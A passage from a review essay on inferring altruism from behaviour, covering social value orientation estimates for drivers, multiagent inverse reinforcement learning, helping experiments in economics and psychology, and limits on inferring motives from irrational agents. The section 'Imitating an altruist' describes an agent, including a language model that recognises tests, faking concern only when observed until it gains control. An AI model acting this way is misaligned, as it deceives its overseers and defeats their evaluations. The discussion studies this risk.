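They could check the estimated angle only in a simulation, where they gave the other driver a true SVO of 80° (λ = 5.7), which made him an extreme altruist. The estimate was vague until the cars began to compete for space, then quickly settled on the true value, and drifted away from it after the merge. The method can therefore recover an SVO when the cars affect each other strongly and the observer has the right rewards. Nobody had measured the SVO of the people in the NGSIM recordings, so the only test on those recordings was prediction error.

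Le and Malikopoulos (2022), in *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, estimate the angle from the last two seconds of driving. They assume that the human driver minimises

$$\cos\varphi\,\bigl[a^2 + 5(v - v_{\max})^2\bigr] + \sin\varphi\,\frac{10^7}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 - r^2}.$$

Here φ is his SVO, a is his acceleration, v is his speed, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two cars' positions relative to the point where they could collide, and r is a safety threshold. The first term is his own cost from accelerating, braking or driving below the speed limit. The second is a shared cost that grows as the cars approach a collision. Le and Malikopoulos set all the other numbers in advance and estimate only φ.

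Every tenth of a second, the car computes what the driver should have done under the current estimate of φ. It compares the resulting costs with those of his actual driving, then shifts φ slightly to reduce the difference. (The printed gradient has the wrong sign for a driver who minimises costs, so an exact copy would shift φ the wrong way.)

A purely selfish driver also wants to avoid a crash, so the second term isn't the other driver's reward. A selfish driver who is unusually nervous will brake early and look altruistic. A driver who prefers to go slower than the limit will also look altruistic, because the formula assumes everyone wants to drive at the limit.

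The automated car then sets its own angle to 90° − φ, so it gives way to selfish drivers and goes ahead of altruistic ones. This avoids a standoff, but drivers who noticed the pattern would have a reason to act selfishly. When Le and Malikopoulos tried the system on two simulated drivers, the car let the egoistic one pass and went ahead of the altruistic one. They don't report how close the estimated angles were to the true ones.

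*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses three seconds of motion to compute a posterior over the angle. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible future paths, then uses the estimate to predict the next five seconds. The paper also fixes the form of the rewards in advance but describes them only loosely. A driver's own reward might penalise hard acceleration, while the social reward favours safe distances and considerate lane changes.

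Predictions that used an estimate of each driver's SVO had an average error of 0.28 metres on the NGSIM data. The error was 0.31 metres when every driver was assumed to have an SVO of 45°, and 0.35 metres for the best earlier method tested.

The one case study by Zhou and colleagues gives reason to doubt the angle they estimate for social value orientation (SVO). A driver travelling at about 7 metres per second kept his speed low while another car merged in front of him, and his estimated SVO rose from about 0° to about 135°. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as strong altruism. But at 135° their formula puts a negative weight on his own reward, so he would be trying to make himself worse off. The method as they describe it also starts from a prior that allows only angles from 0° to 90°, so no amount of data could produce an estimate of 135°. A simpler explanation is that the method wrongly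 classified slow driving as generosity.

Work from 2026 hasn't solved this problem. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates the SVO angle at each moment from preset reward terms that are always positive, so the angle stays between 0° and 90° and can't represent hostility. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) sets the weight on the partner's interests equal to the weight on the vehicle's own instead of estimating it.

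*Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each simulated road user has a hidden disposition, so the right answer is known. The AI model under test is given positions, speeds, recent motion and earlier messages, and must decide whether to proceed, yield or stop. Two scenes can look identical at first but require opposite actions, depending on whether the other driver then brakes or holds speed. But the score depends on the model's manoeuvres and their results, so a model could do well without distinguishing a driver who cares from one who has time to spare.

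A better test of an SVO estimate would be to give people the SVO Slider Measure, then estimate their SVO from how they drive in a simulator while varying how late they are for an appointment. Slider scores only weakly predict behaviour in other settings, so a close match with the estimates would be surprising. If a driver's estimated SVO rises whenever he has time to spare, the method is partly measuring how rushed he is.

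### When agents don't know each other's goals

These driving methods also assume that each driver knows what the other wants. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), a paper on generating traffic simulations, argues that this is unrealistic because drivers generally can't observe each other's goals. On this view, a driver can be altruistic only about things he can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. For example, he won't make room for someone who needs the next exit if he can't tell that they need it.

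An observer who ignores an agent's uncertainty about what others need will underestimate its altruism. Suppose passing a tomato lowers the chef's own reward by 0.2 and raises her colleague's by 1, because he needs it. She weights his reward as much as her own (λ = 1), but thinks there is only a 50% chance that he needs the tomato. Passing it is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to her, so at β = 1 she does it 57% of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows what he needs will conclude that λ = 0.5. Once she is 90% sure that he needs it, the same observer will conclude that λ = 0.9, although her λ is still 1.

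Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, estimate what each agent could have learned about its teammate and take this into account when inferring its reward. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to them. In their simulation, a medic and an explorer search a grid for victims. The medic can treat victims and call for help, but both agents must be present to evacuate anyone. To infer the explorer's reward, the observer takes five steps:

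1. List some rewards that the medic might plausibly have, such as caring only about the medical tasks or only about the social side of the work.
2. Go through the recording and update the probability of each one after every action the medic takes. This gives an estimate of what the explorer believed about the medic at each moment.
3. Guess the weights in the explorer's reward, and simulate an explorer who plans with those weights and those changing beliefs.
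4. Compare the simulated explorer with the real one on how much it searches, how often it evacuates victims and how far it stays from the medic when the medic calls.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the differences, and repeat from step 3 until they settle.

The observer then does the same for the medic. Because she estimates each agent separately, she never has to compute a joint equilibrium. She could carry out step 2 live, but the later steps need a set of recordings. Wu and colleagues used 16, each 25 steps long.

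The results for the explorer show that its behaviour did little to determine the weights. The last three columns give the estimated weights under different assumptions about what the explorer believed.

| What the explorer values | True weight | Knows the medic's true reward | Chooses among true, opposite and no goals | Chooses among no goals, task only and social only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the medic when called | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
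| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

In all three cases, an explorer with the estimated weights behaved much like the original, but the weight on answering calls ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the total. The weights for the explorer's helpfulness clearly differed between the estimate that used theory of mind and the one that assumed each agent knew the other's reward, although Wu and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as very close.

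The likely cause is that the explorer values evacuations and can't carry them out alone, so it has a reason to go to the medic even if it doesn't value helping. Similarly, a chef may pass tomatoes because she likes passing them. The weight on answering calls isn't λ either, because it rewards the explorer for approaching a caller whether or not the medic benefits.

The estimates also depend on the list of possible rewards. When Wu and colleagues assumed that each agent always believed its teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the estimated weights never settled. The most accurate estimate of helpfulness came from a list that didn't include the medic's true reward, but with only 16 recordings this may have been luck. Wu and colleagues suggest adding each round's estimated rewards to the list and repeating the process until the estimates stop changing.

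In a second experiment, the recorded agents did start out ignorant of each other's rewards and learn during the task. The method again reproduced their behaviour fairly well, but Wu and colleagues don't report the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method recovered the agents' motives.

### Assuming that others are like oneself

An observer who is also a participant can use her own rewards as a guide to other people's. If she loves chocolate and sees someone happily eating liquorice, she can guess that he feels about liquorice as she does about chocolate. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into an IRL method by assuming that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values to a similar degree.

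In their method, the observer is learning to collect red pellets in a grid while another agent collects pellets of a different colour. A neural network alters the scene facing the other agent so that the observer's best action would match what the other agent did, while keeping the changes as small as possible. In practice, it tends to recolour the other agent's pellets red and replace the original red pellets with floor. The observer then uses its own valuation of the altered scene as the value of the other agent's action, and subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward, much as MAMQL does.

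Senadeera and colleagues say that this gives a unique reward, whereas ordinary IRL leaves many possible rewards. It also puts both agents' rewards on a similar scale, which an observer needs in order to estimate λ. But both benefits depend on the assumption, and if the other agent values its pellets less than the observer values the red ones, the observer will overestimate how much help is worth to that agent and so underestimate the altruism of anyone who helps it.

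The assumption can also lead to the wrong inferred reward. In one game, a pellet lay behind a locked door, and only the observer could open it, by stepping on a button in front of the door. The other agent often headed for the door, so the network sometimes replaced the button with a red pellet, as if the other agent wanted the button itself.

The estimates were still useful for deciding how to help. In a game where the other agent was locked in, an observer that took the estimated rewards into account opened the door in 99% or 83% of games, depending on the version of the network, compared with 99% for an earlier method and 44% for a selfish observer. In the game with the locked-away pellet, an observer using the new method opened the door in about 40% of games, compared with 17% for the earlier method and 9% for the selfish observer.

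Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the observer's or have little in common with them. Altruism may be an example. A selfish observer has no concern for others to use as a reference, so if it sees one agent open a door for another, it can only explain this by assuming that the agent likes something the observer also values.

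### How people judge helpers

People judge helpfulness from very short episodes, and psychologists have asked how early in life this begins. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which infants watched puppets try to climb a hill, open a box with a toy inside or get back a ball, while other puppets helped or hindered them. The infants tended to reach for and look at the puppets that had helped.

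*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) proposes that people make such judgements by inverse planning, or working out which goal would have made an agent's actions sensible. For each possible goal, including helping and hindering, the model predicts what a roughly rational agent would do, given the obstacles and what it expects the other agent to do. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal from the agent's actions. Helping corresponds to a positive λ and hindering to a negative one.

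Ullman and colleagues compared people's judgements with an inverse planning model and a simpler model based on visual cues, such as whether one agent moves towards another. The evidence favoured inverse planning. Visual cues can be misleading. Suppose a chef walks away from her colleague to fetch a pan he needs. Her direction suggests avoidance, but a planning model can recognise help because it takes into account where the pan is and what he wants to cook. Similarly, someone trapped in a corner may have to run towards the person she is fleeing.

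This supports inverse planning as an account of what people infer, but it doesn't show that they infer correctly. If people and the model both assume that an agent knows what the other agent wants, their inferences will agree but share the same mistake when the agent doesn't know.

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* that infants consider helpers' mental states when judging them, not only simpler features of what they do. Their evidence comes from experiments with ten-month-olds, supported by a Bayesian model. If they are right, people start to distinguish between behavioural and motivational altruism before they can talk.

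This inference is much easier in the puppet shows than on the road. The climber's repeated attempts make its goal obvious, and pushing the climber uphill serves no visible goal of the helper's own. A driver who sees another car slow down often doesn't know where it is going or how much its driver loses by slowing down.

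## Separating altruism from other reasons to help

Economists and psychologists have designed experiments in which altruism and a rival motive lead to different choices. Most of these experiments used students and small sums of money.

### Expected return

Suppose helping costs the chef 1, and her colleague repays her with 1.5 in the next round with probability 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the repayment is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08 to her, so a selfish chef gains 0.08 by helping. In the last round nobody can repay her, and helping just costs her 1. For a chef with λ = 0.5 whose help is worth 2 to her colleague, concern for him adds 1 to the value of helping in every round, if we ignore what repaying costs him. At β = 1, the two chefs help this often:

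| Chef | Earlier rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 52% | 27% |
| λ = 0.5 | 75% | 50% |

Both chefs help less in the last round, and their log-odds of helping fall by the same amount, 1.08. The drop shows that a chef expected repayment, but not that she is selfish. To estimate λ, the observer has to look at how often the chef still helps in the last round, which happens only once per series. Over 20 series, the selfish chef would help in about five last rounds and the altruist in about ten, a gap of roughly two standard deviations. The chef must also know that the round is the last. If she thinks she may work with her colleague again, she still has a reason to earn his goodwill.

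When strangers play a game only once, neither can expect the other to repay help later. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 people at Tilburg University make choices in 18 such games. Six were sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other then responds. The responder has nothing further to gain from her partner, yet 31% of responders cooperated when their partner had cooperated, compared with only 6% when their partner had defected.

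Although expected return can't explain the 31%, a constant λ doesn't explain why responders helped more often after cooperation than after defection. In one of the games, a responder whose partner had cooperated could give up 15 points so that he gained 45. If he had defected, she could give up only 5 points so that he gained 55. Anyone with a constant λ who helped in the first case should also have helped in the second, where the responder gave up less and the partner gained more. But 29% cooperated after cooperation and 13% after defection. Responders may have been rewarding kindness, or they may have cared less about a partner who would end up ahead of them.

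Expected return can also matter within a single game. In a trust game, the first player can take a safe payoff or invest. If she invests, her partner either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked all participants how many partners they expected to share. The table compares two games in which both players got 30 points if the first player didn't invest. The expected gains are based on the participants' average belief.

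| Payoffs if the partner shares | Payoffs if he keeps | Expected to share | Investor's expected gain | Partner's expected gain | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 20, 80 | 42% | 11 | 46 | 62% |
| 50, 50 | 10, 90 | 19% | −12 | 52 | 18% |

Far fewer people invested when they could expect to lose by it, although their partners stood to gain slightly more. The 18% who still invested may have been altruistic, or they may have expected better of their partners than the average person did. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore use each person's own stated beliefs to estimate that person's preferences.

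### Warm glow

The economist James Andreoni suggested around 1990 that donors also enjoy the act of giving, whatever the recipient gains, and called this enjoyment warm glow. In the λ model, warm glow is part of the intrinsic reward w, the chef's liking for the act.

Warm glow and altruism lead to different behaviour when somebody else helps first. If another chef has already brought the colleague a tomato, an altruistic chef who cares about the colleague's soup has little reason to bring a second one, while a chef who simply likes passing tomatoes has as much reason as before.

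In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) ran this test with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They matched each student with a child whose home had extensive fire damage. The student divided a sum between herself and books for the child, and a foundation added a fixed amount for the books. Nobody else was buying the child books, so the student's choice determined the total spent on them.

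Suppose a student puts a weight of 0.4 on keeping money and 0.6 on giving it to a child, with logarithmic utility for each. She might care about the total the child receives or only about the size of her own gift.

| Foundation gives | Student has | Gift if she cares about the total | Gift if she cares only about her own gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $46 | $26.00 | $27.60 |
| $10 | $40 | $20.00 | $24.00 |
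| $4 | $40 | $22.40 | $24.00 |

If the experimenter moves $6 from the student to the foundation, the student who cares about the total cuts her gift by the full $6, because she still wants the child to have $30. Economists call this complete crowd-out. The warm-glow giver cuts her gift by $3.60, and only because she is poorer. If the foundation gives $6 more while the student keeps her $40, the warm-glow giver doesn't change her gift, while the student who cares about the total cuts hers by $2.40.

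When the foundation was giving $4, each dollar that the researchers moved from the students to the foundation reduced the students' gifts by 97 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar (complete crowd-out). When the foundation was giving $28, the reduction was 82 cents. We would expect this pattern if the students gave out of both altruism and warm glow, because another book matters less when a child already has more of them, so warm glow makes up more of the reason to give. The evidence that crowd-out was lower at $28 is only moderate, though (p = 0.07).

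The evidence against pure warm glow is stronger. People who give only for the warm glow wouldn't cut their gifts when the foundation gave more and their own money stayed the same. The students cut theirs by 64 cents per extra dollar at the low level and 42 cents at the high level.

Earlier experiments had mostly measured crowd-out at a single level, which isn't enough to separate altruism from warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that crowd-out of 80% fits both someone who gives only for the warm glow and someone who puts four times as much weight on altruism as on warm glow. Six budgets per student let them estimate the two weights separately, and they got 0.594 for altruism and 0.021 for warm glow. Fitting each student individually, they classified 37 as giving only out of altruism, 33 as having both motives and eight as giving only for the warm glow. They couldn't fit the other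 seven, who nearly always gave everything or nothing.

This is good evidence that most of these students cared about what the child received, but it doesn't show why. A student who is upset by the thought of a child with no books, and feels better once the child has some, would also give less when the foundation gives more.

### Relief of one's own distress

Suppose that hearing her colleague curse over his empty pot lowers a selfish chef's reward by 1.5, and bringing him a tomato lowers it by 1. If her only alternative to helping is to stay and do nothing, helping is better by 0.5, so at β = 1 she helps 62% of the time. If her alternative is to leave and work in the cold room with no loss of reward, leaving is better than helping by 1, and she helps only 27% of the time. A chef who isn't bothered by the cursing but has λ = 0.75, and whose help is worth 2 to the colleague, would help 62%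 of the time in both cases, because leaving does nothing for the colleague.

Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this idea in an experiment published in 1981. Students watched a young woman, Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks and finding them very unpleasant. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, students with an easy escape could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while the others would have to watch all ten. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers told some that Elaine's interests and values were very similar to their own and others that hers were very different.

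| | Took Elaine's place, easy escape | Took Elaine's place, hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

These percentages are rough because each group had only 11 students, but the pattern is clear. Most low-empathy students left if they could, as we would expect if they wanted to relieve their own distress. High-empathy students helped whether or not they could leave.

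Critics proposed several selfish explanations for why the high-empathy students helped. One is that leaving the room wouldn't have stopped them thinking about Elaine. In 2009 Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and they help others in order to feel better. They told some participants that a drug had temporarily frozen their mood, so that helping couldn't improve it, and those participants helped less. Batson's group replied in 1989 with experiments in which participants expected something else to improve their mood soon, so they didn't need to help in order to feel better. High-empathy participants still helped. The reply is persuasive but not decisive, because the two groups manipulated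 mood differently, and participants who believe that a drug is controlling their feelings may also pay less attention to somebody else's.

Another suggestion was that people who feel empathy want the satisfaction of having helped. If so, they should be disappointed when somebody else helps first. In 1988, Batson's group found that empathic people were about as pleased when the person's troubles ended without their help as when they had helped, which agrees with the crowd-out result. Cialdini's group later argued that empathy makes people see the other person as partly themselves, in which case helping that person isn't really concern for another.

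Together, these experiments make simple escape an unlikely explanation of why people who feel empathy help. But they can't rule out that a helper feels bad whenever she believes another person is suffering, even after she leaves, and helps to stop that feeling. In the λ model, her effective reward falls whenever she thinks the other person's does, so she has a positive λ. She differs from an altruist who wants the other person's welfare for its own sake only when her beliefs about that welfare are false. If she only wants to stop feeling bad, somebody could satisfy her just as well by telling her, falsely, that her colleague has had his soup.

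### Choosing not to know

Experimenters can't easily offer people comforting lies, but they can let people avoid finding out whether their choices hurt someone else. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a dictator game with two options. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of dictators chose B. In another version, the dictator's payoffs were the same, but there was a 50% chance that the recipient's payoffs were swapped, so that A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out for free which payoffs applied, but 44% didn't. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 37% chose B.

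A dictator who chooses B in the open version gives up $1 so that the recipient gains $4, so if she makes no mistakes, her λ is above 1/4. Knowing the payoffs would then be worth (4λ − 1)/2 to her on average, because she could choose B when the recipient needs it and A otherwise. Everyone who chose B out of altruism should therefore also have clicked to see the payoffs.

Mistakes can explain part of the gap. A dictator with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 would choose B 73% of the time in the open version. In the hidden version she would click 64% of the time and choose B in 56% of the cases where interests conflicted. This 17-point drop is about half the actual drop.

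The average effect in later work is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, finds that 40% avoid the information and that altruistic choices fall by 15.6 percentage points. Mistakes alone would produce at least as large a drop in this example, so the drop by itself is weak evidence that people are looking for an excuse, though the meta-analysis also reports other evidence consistent with excuse-seeking. An observer could test the two explanations by raising the stakes. If the recipient stood to lose $40 instead of $4, an altruist who sometimes makes mistakes would almost always click, whereas someone who wants an excuse would have at least as much reason not to know.

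People who avoid the information may be protecting how others see them or how they see themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment so that not even the researchers could tell who had chosen what. Dictators opened one of two folders, so finding out took no extra effort. The share choosing B still fell from 78% to 22%. The sample was tiny (54 students, half of them recipients), but the result suggests that the effect doesn't require an audience.

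How much people give can also depend on what the recipient will know. Spiekermann reports an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner in which 701 members of the public decided how to divide either €1,000 or €3,000. Some recipients would learn the size of the sum, while others would learn only what they had received. Among people dividing €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the recipient wouldn't know the total, which would look like an even split of €1,000. When the recipient would know, 2.6% gave that amount. Someone who cares only about what the recipient gets would give the same amount either way. But the difference is just five percentage points, so hardly anyone gave €500 to pass it off as half of €1,000.

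In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) separate three mechanisms that the original work did not distinguish: expected damage to one's image, a change in what people think the norms require, and expected guilt. Spiekermann takes the second seriously. Some people may believe that fairness obliges them to make a sacrifice when they know it will help, but not when they are unsure. Their concern for fairness would be real, but an observer would still be wrong to describe it as a constant λ.

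### When taking is allowed

An observer can also test a giver by adding a more selfish option. In a standard dictator game, the most selfish option is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave recipients $5 and dictators $10, up to $5 of which they could pass on. In some versions, dictators could also take money from the recipient.

| What the dictator could do | Gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
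|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

If a dictator gives $1 because she prefers that outcome to keeping the money, she should still prefer it when she could also take $1. Under the logit rule, the new option can attract some choices, but it should draw them proportionally from the old options, so the ratio of people who give to people who do nothing should stay the same. In the standard game, 17 people gave and seven did nothing. When both players had earned their money and taking was possible, three gave and 31 did nothing.

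List suggests that a dictator who could have taken $5 but took nothing already appears decent, to herself and to others, even if she gives nothing. Dictators may also have read the option to take as a hint that all the money was theirs to claim. Under either explanation, an observer who estimated λ from the standard game would expect far more giving than she would see once taking was possible. In the kitchen, the observer should include occasions when the chef could take her colleague's tomato.

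When the money had been earned, 34 of the 47 dictators took nothing, although taking $5 would have cost them nothing. A constant λ below 1 doesn't explain this, because a dictator with such a λ would value each dollar she took more than she minded the recipient losing it. These dictators may have been following a rule against taking what somebody else has earned.

### Acting on principle

Economists describe the moral concern mentioned earlier, about what would happen if everybody acted the same way, as Kantian. They model it as

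$$U = (1-\kappa)\cdot \text{own payoff} + \kappa \cdot \text{own payoff if the other person acted the same way}.$$

Here κ is the strength of the concern, from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for someone who considers nothing else. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) credits this idea to Alger and Weibull, who call a person with this concern *homo moralis*. They proved that evolution favours a κ equal to how strongly similar individuals tend to meet each other, which is zero when matching is random. If friends are more alike than strangers in a market, people may therefore act on principle more with friends. An observer shouldn't assume that κ is the same in both settings.

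Van Leeuwen and Alger show that dictator games can't separate Kantian morality (κ) from altruism (λ). Suppose two people are equally likely to be the dictator, and each dollar given becomes m dollars. An altruist gives everything if λm is above 1. A Kantian considers what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. If everyone gave, she would lose a dollar as the dictator for every m dollars she would receive as the recipient, and she gives everything if κm is above 1. At m = 2, a person with λ = 0.6 and a person with κ = 0.6 both give everything.

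Altruistic and Kantian agents behave differently when the result depends on what the other person does. Suppose a pot is too heavy for one chef. If both chefs lift, each gains 3. If only one lifts, she hurts her back and loses 1, while the other gains nothing. If a chef is sure that her colleague won't lift, altruism gives her no reason to lift, however large her λ, because lifting alone doesn't help him. A Kantian chef with the same belief values lifting at −(1 − κ) + 3κ, so she lifts if κ is above 1/4.

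To use this difference, the observer needs to know what each player expects and what she would have done in the other role. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore had everyone choose in both roles in all 18 games and paid them for accurate predictions. Among the 109 people whose estimates were moderate in size, the median κ was 0.18 and most had a positive κ. Most also slightly preferred being ahead.

Someone with that combination can mislead an observer. Take a trust game in which the investor's partner can share, leaving both with 70, or keep the proceeds, leaving 80 for herself and 20 for the investor. Suppose the partner has κ = 0.3 and likes being ahead, with b = −0.05 in the Fehr–Schmidt notation. In van Leeuwen and Alger's model, and assuming that she would have invested herself, sharing is worth

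$$0.7\times(70-80) - 0.05\times 60 + 0.3\times(140-100) = 2$$

more to her than keeping. She shares, and an observer without a term for principle concludes that λ is above 0.2, since she gave up 10 so that the investor gained 50. Her actual λ when ahead is about −0.05.

In the published version, van Leeuwen and Alger sort their subjects into two or three types, all with a Kantian concern combined with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both. Adding the Kantian concern also improved predictions of choices not used to fit the model. The 96 people in *Social preferences or moral concerns* come from the same experiment, so that paper's moral type isn't independent confirmation. κ also doesn't cover every principle. For instance, the dictators who refused to take earned money may have been respecting property without asking what would happen if everyone took such money.

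### Imitating an altruist

Suppose a selfish chef wants the observer to believe that λ = 0.5, and this reputation is worth 10 to her. She works out what an altruist with λ = 0.5 would do and does the same whenever somebody is watching. She brings fewer tomatoes when another chef has already brought some, finds out what her colleague needs and helps in the last round. The observer can't distinguish her from a real altruist using recordings made while somebody is watching her, however many there are.

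The two chefs would behave differently in an unobserved kitchen, where the imitator has no reason to help. A hidden camera would reveal this difference only if she believes that nobody is watching. If helping lowers her utility by 1, and being seen to refuse would lose her a reputation worth 10, she helps whenever she thinks the chance of being seen is above 10%. The observer must make her more than 90% sure that she is alone, but an agent that knows about hidden cameras, or a language model that recognises a test, may never be that sure.

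Cases where helping requires a large sacrifice could separate an altruist from an imitator even when both know they are being watched. Suppose the helper loses 12 by helping and the colleague gains 40. An altruist with λ = 0.5 gains 20 − 12 = 8 overall, so she helps. The imitator would lose 12 to keep a reputation worth 10, so she refuses. But the observer doesn't know what the reputation is worth and may not have the resources to set up a test that requires a larger sacrifice. If the reputation will get the chef the keys to the restaurant, it could be worth more than anything the observer can make the chef give up in a test. The observer may then see the difference only after handing over the keys, when the chef no longer needs her good opinion.

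## Mistakes and false beliefs in the observed agent

A chef who cares about her colleague may still fail to help him, because she doesn't know what he needs or because she drops the tomato on the way. All the estimates so far depend on a rule for how an agent turns what it wants into what it does, usually the logit rule with the assumption that the agent has correct beliefs about the kitchen. Even Villin and Dimitrakakis's policy-first method uses such a rule to score candidate rewards. If the rule is wrong for this chef, the observer's estimate of λ can be wrong no matter how many shifts the observer records.

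### Any reward fits with the right planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this rule a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, since one such planner returns the policy whatever the reward function is. A chef with that planner would pass tomatoes even if she wanted her colleague to starve.

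Recording more groups reduced the earlier ambiguities because the logit rule linked the chef's choices in one group to her choices in another. Without a rule to link them, recording more groups doesn't help.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward, and some absurd explanations count as very simple by this measure. In one, the chef wants nothing and acts from habit. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state and considers only the immediate reward. Any planner and reward that explain the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, so the program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The absurd explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so their programs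 are close to the minimum length.

A realistic explanation also has to include how the chef goes wrong, and by how much. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the absurd ones, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

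### The malicious bungler

For altruism, the most awkward alternative explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. If a reward and a planner explain the chef's behaviour, then the negative of that reward also explains it when paired with a planner that treats every reward as its negative. The program for this reversed pair is barely longer, because it adds only a couple of minus signs.

The earlier chef with λ = 1 loses 0.2 by passing a tomato worth 1 to her colleague, and she does it 69% of the time at β = 1. Suppose a second chef has the same parameters and rewards of her own, but with the signs reversed. She gains 0.2 by passing and has λ = −1, so passing is worth −0.8 to her. But her β of −1 makes worse options more likely, so she also passes 69% of the time. The two chefs would behave identically in every kitchen and with every colleague, even though the first wants to help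 and acts fairly well, while the second wants to harm and usually fails.

If the observer also reverses its interpretation of the colleague, λ keeps its sign, but helping the colleague now means keeping tomatoes away from him. Under this interpretation, the colleague hates tomatoes and takes them by mistake, and a chef with λ = 1 wants to help but passes them by mistake.

Nobody believes in the malicious bungler, who means to do harm but helps by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the recordings don't rule her out, so we must be relying on other beliefs when we reject her. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's motives. The argument seems right, but an observer who has made some assumptions can still learn a great deal, as long as she knows which ones she made and what she can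 infer from them.

### What the assumptions buy

The mildest assumption is that the agent is reasonably competent. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of it. This assumption rules out the malicious bungler and so fixes the sign of the chef's preference, but it constrains the size of λ much less.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an observer who wrongly assumes the logit rule will still infer a reward under which the right actions are best, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The agent can otherwise err in any way. If the chef passes the tomato more often than she keeps it, the observer can conclude that λ is above 0.2. But the observer can't conclude from a 69% pass rate that λ = 1, because a chef who errs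 by some other rule might pass that often with λ = 0.3 or λ = 3.

Evidence from other tasks can help with the size. If the chef earns money for each tomato she sorts, the observer knows roughly what she wants and can learn what kinds of mistakes she makes, then allow for them when the chef works with a colleague. Shah and colleagues warn that this relies on the agent planning in the same way in both tasks. That is a strong assumption because people have special rules of thumb for particular tasks, and a chef may well be more attentive when she is paid for each tomato than when she helps with a colleague's soup.

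The observer can also correct for a bias that psychologists have documented, but assuming the wrong bias can lead to worse inferences than assuming none. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead assumes that the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

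Biology partly supports the assumption of competence, because an animal that always chose its worst option would leave few descendants. But biology is a poor guide to what the animal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for. Similarly, training would normally correct an artificial agent that kept choosing the lowest-scoring options, so the agent is probably competent at what its designers trained it to do. That doesn't establish what it wants, or that it will be equally competent elsewhere.

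### Wrong about the other person

A competent chef can still have false beliefs. Suppose a tomato is worth 2 to her colleague, but she thinks it is worth 1. If λ = 1 and she loses 0.2 by passing it, she values passing it at 0.8. An observer who assumes that she knows the true figure solves −0.2 + 2λ = 0.8 and reports λ = 0.5. More recordings would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

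The chef in each row below has λ = 1 and β = 1, and values passing a tomato at 0.8. The observer knows β and the colleague's true gain and assumes the chef sees everything and never fumbles.

| The chef's problem | What the observer records | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
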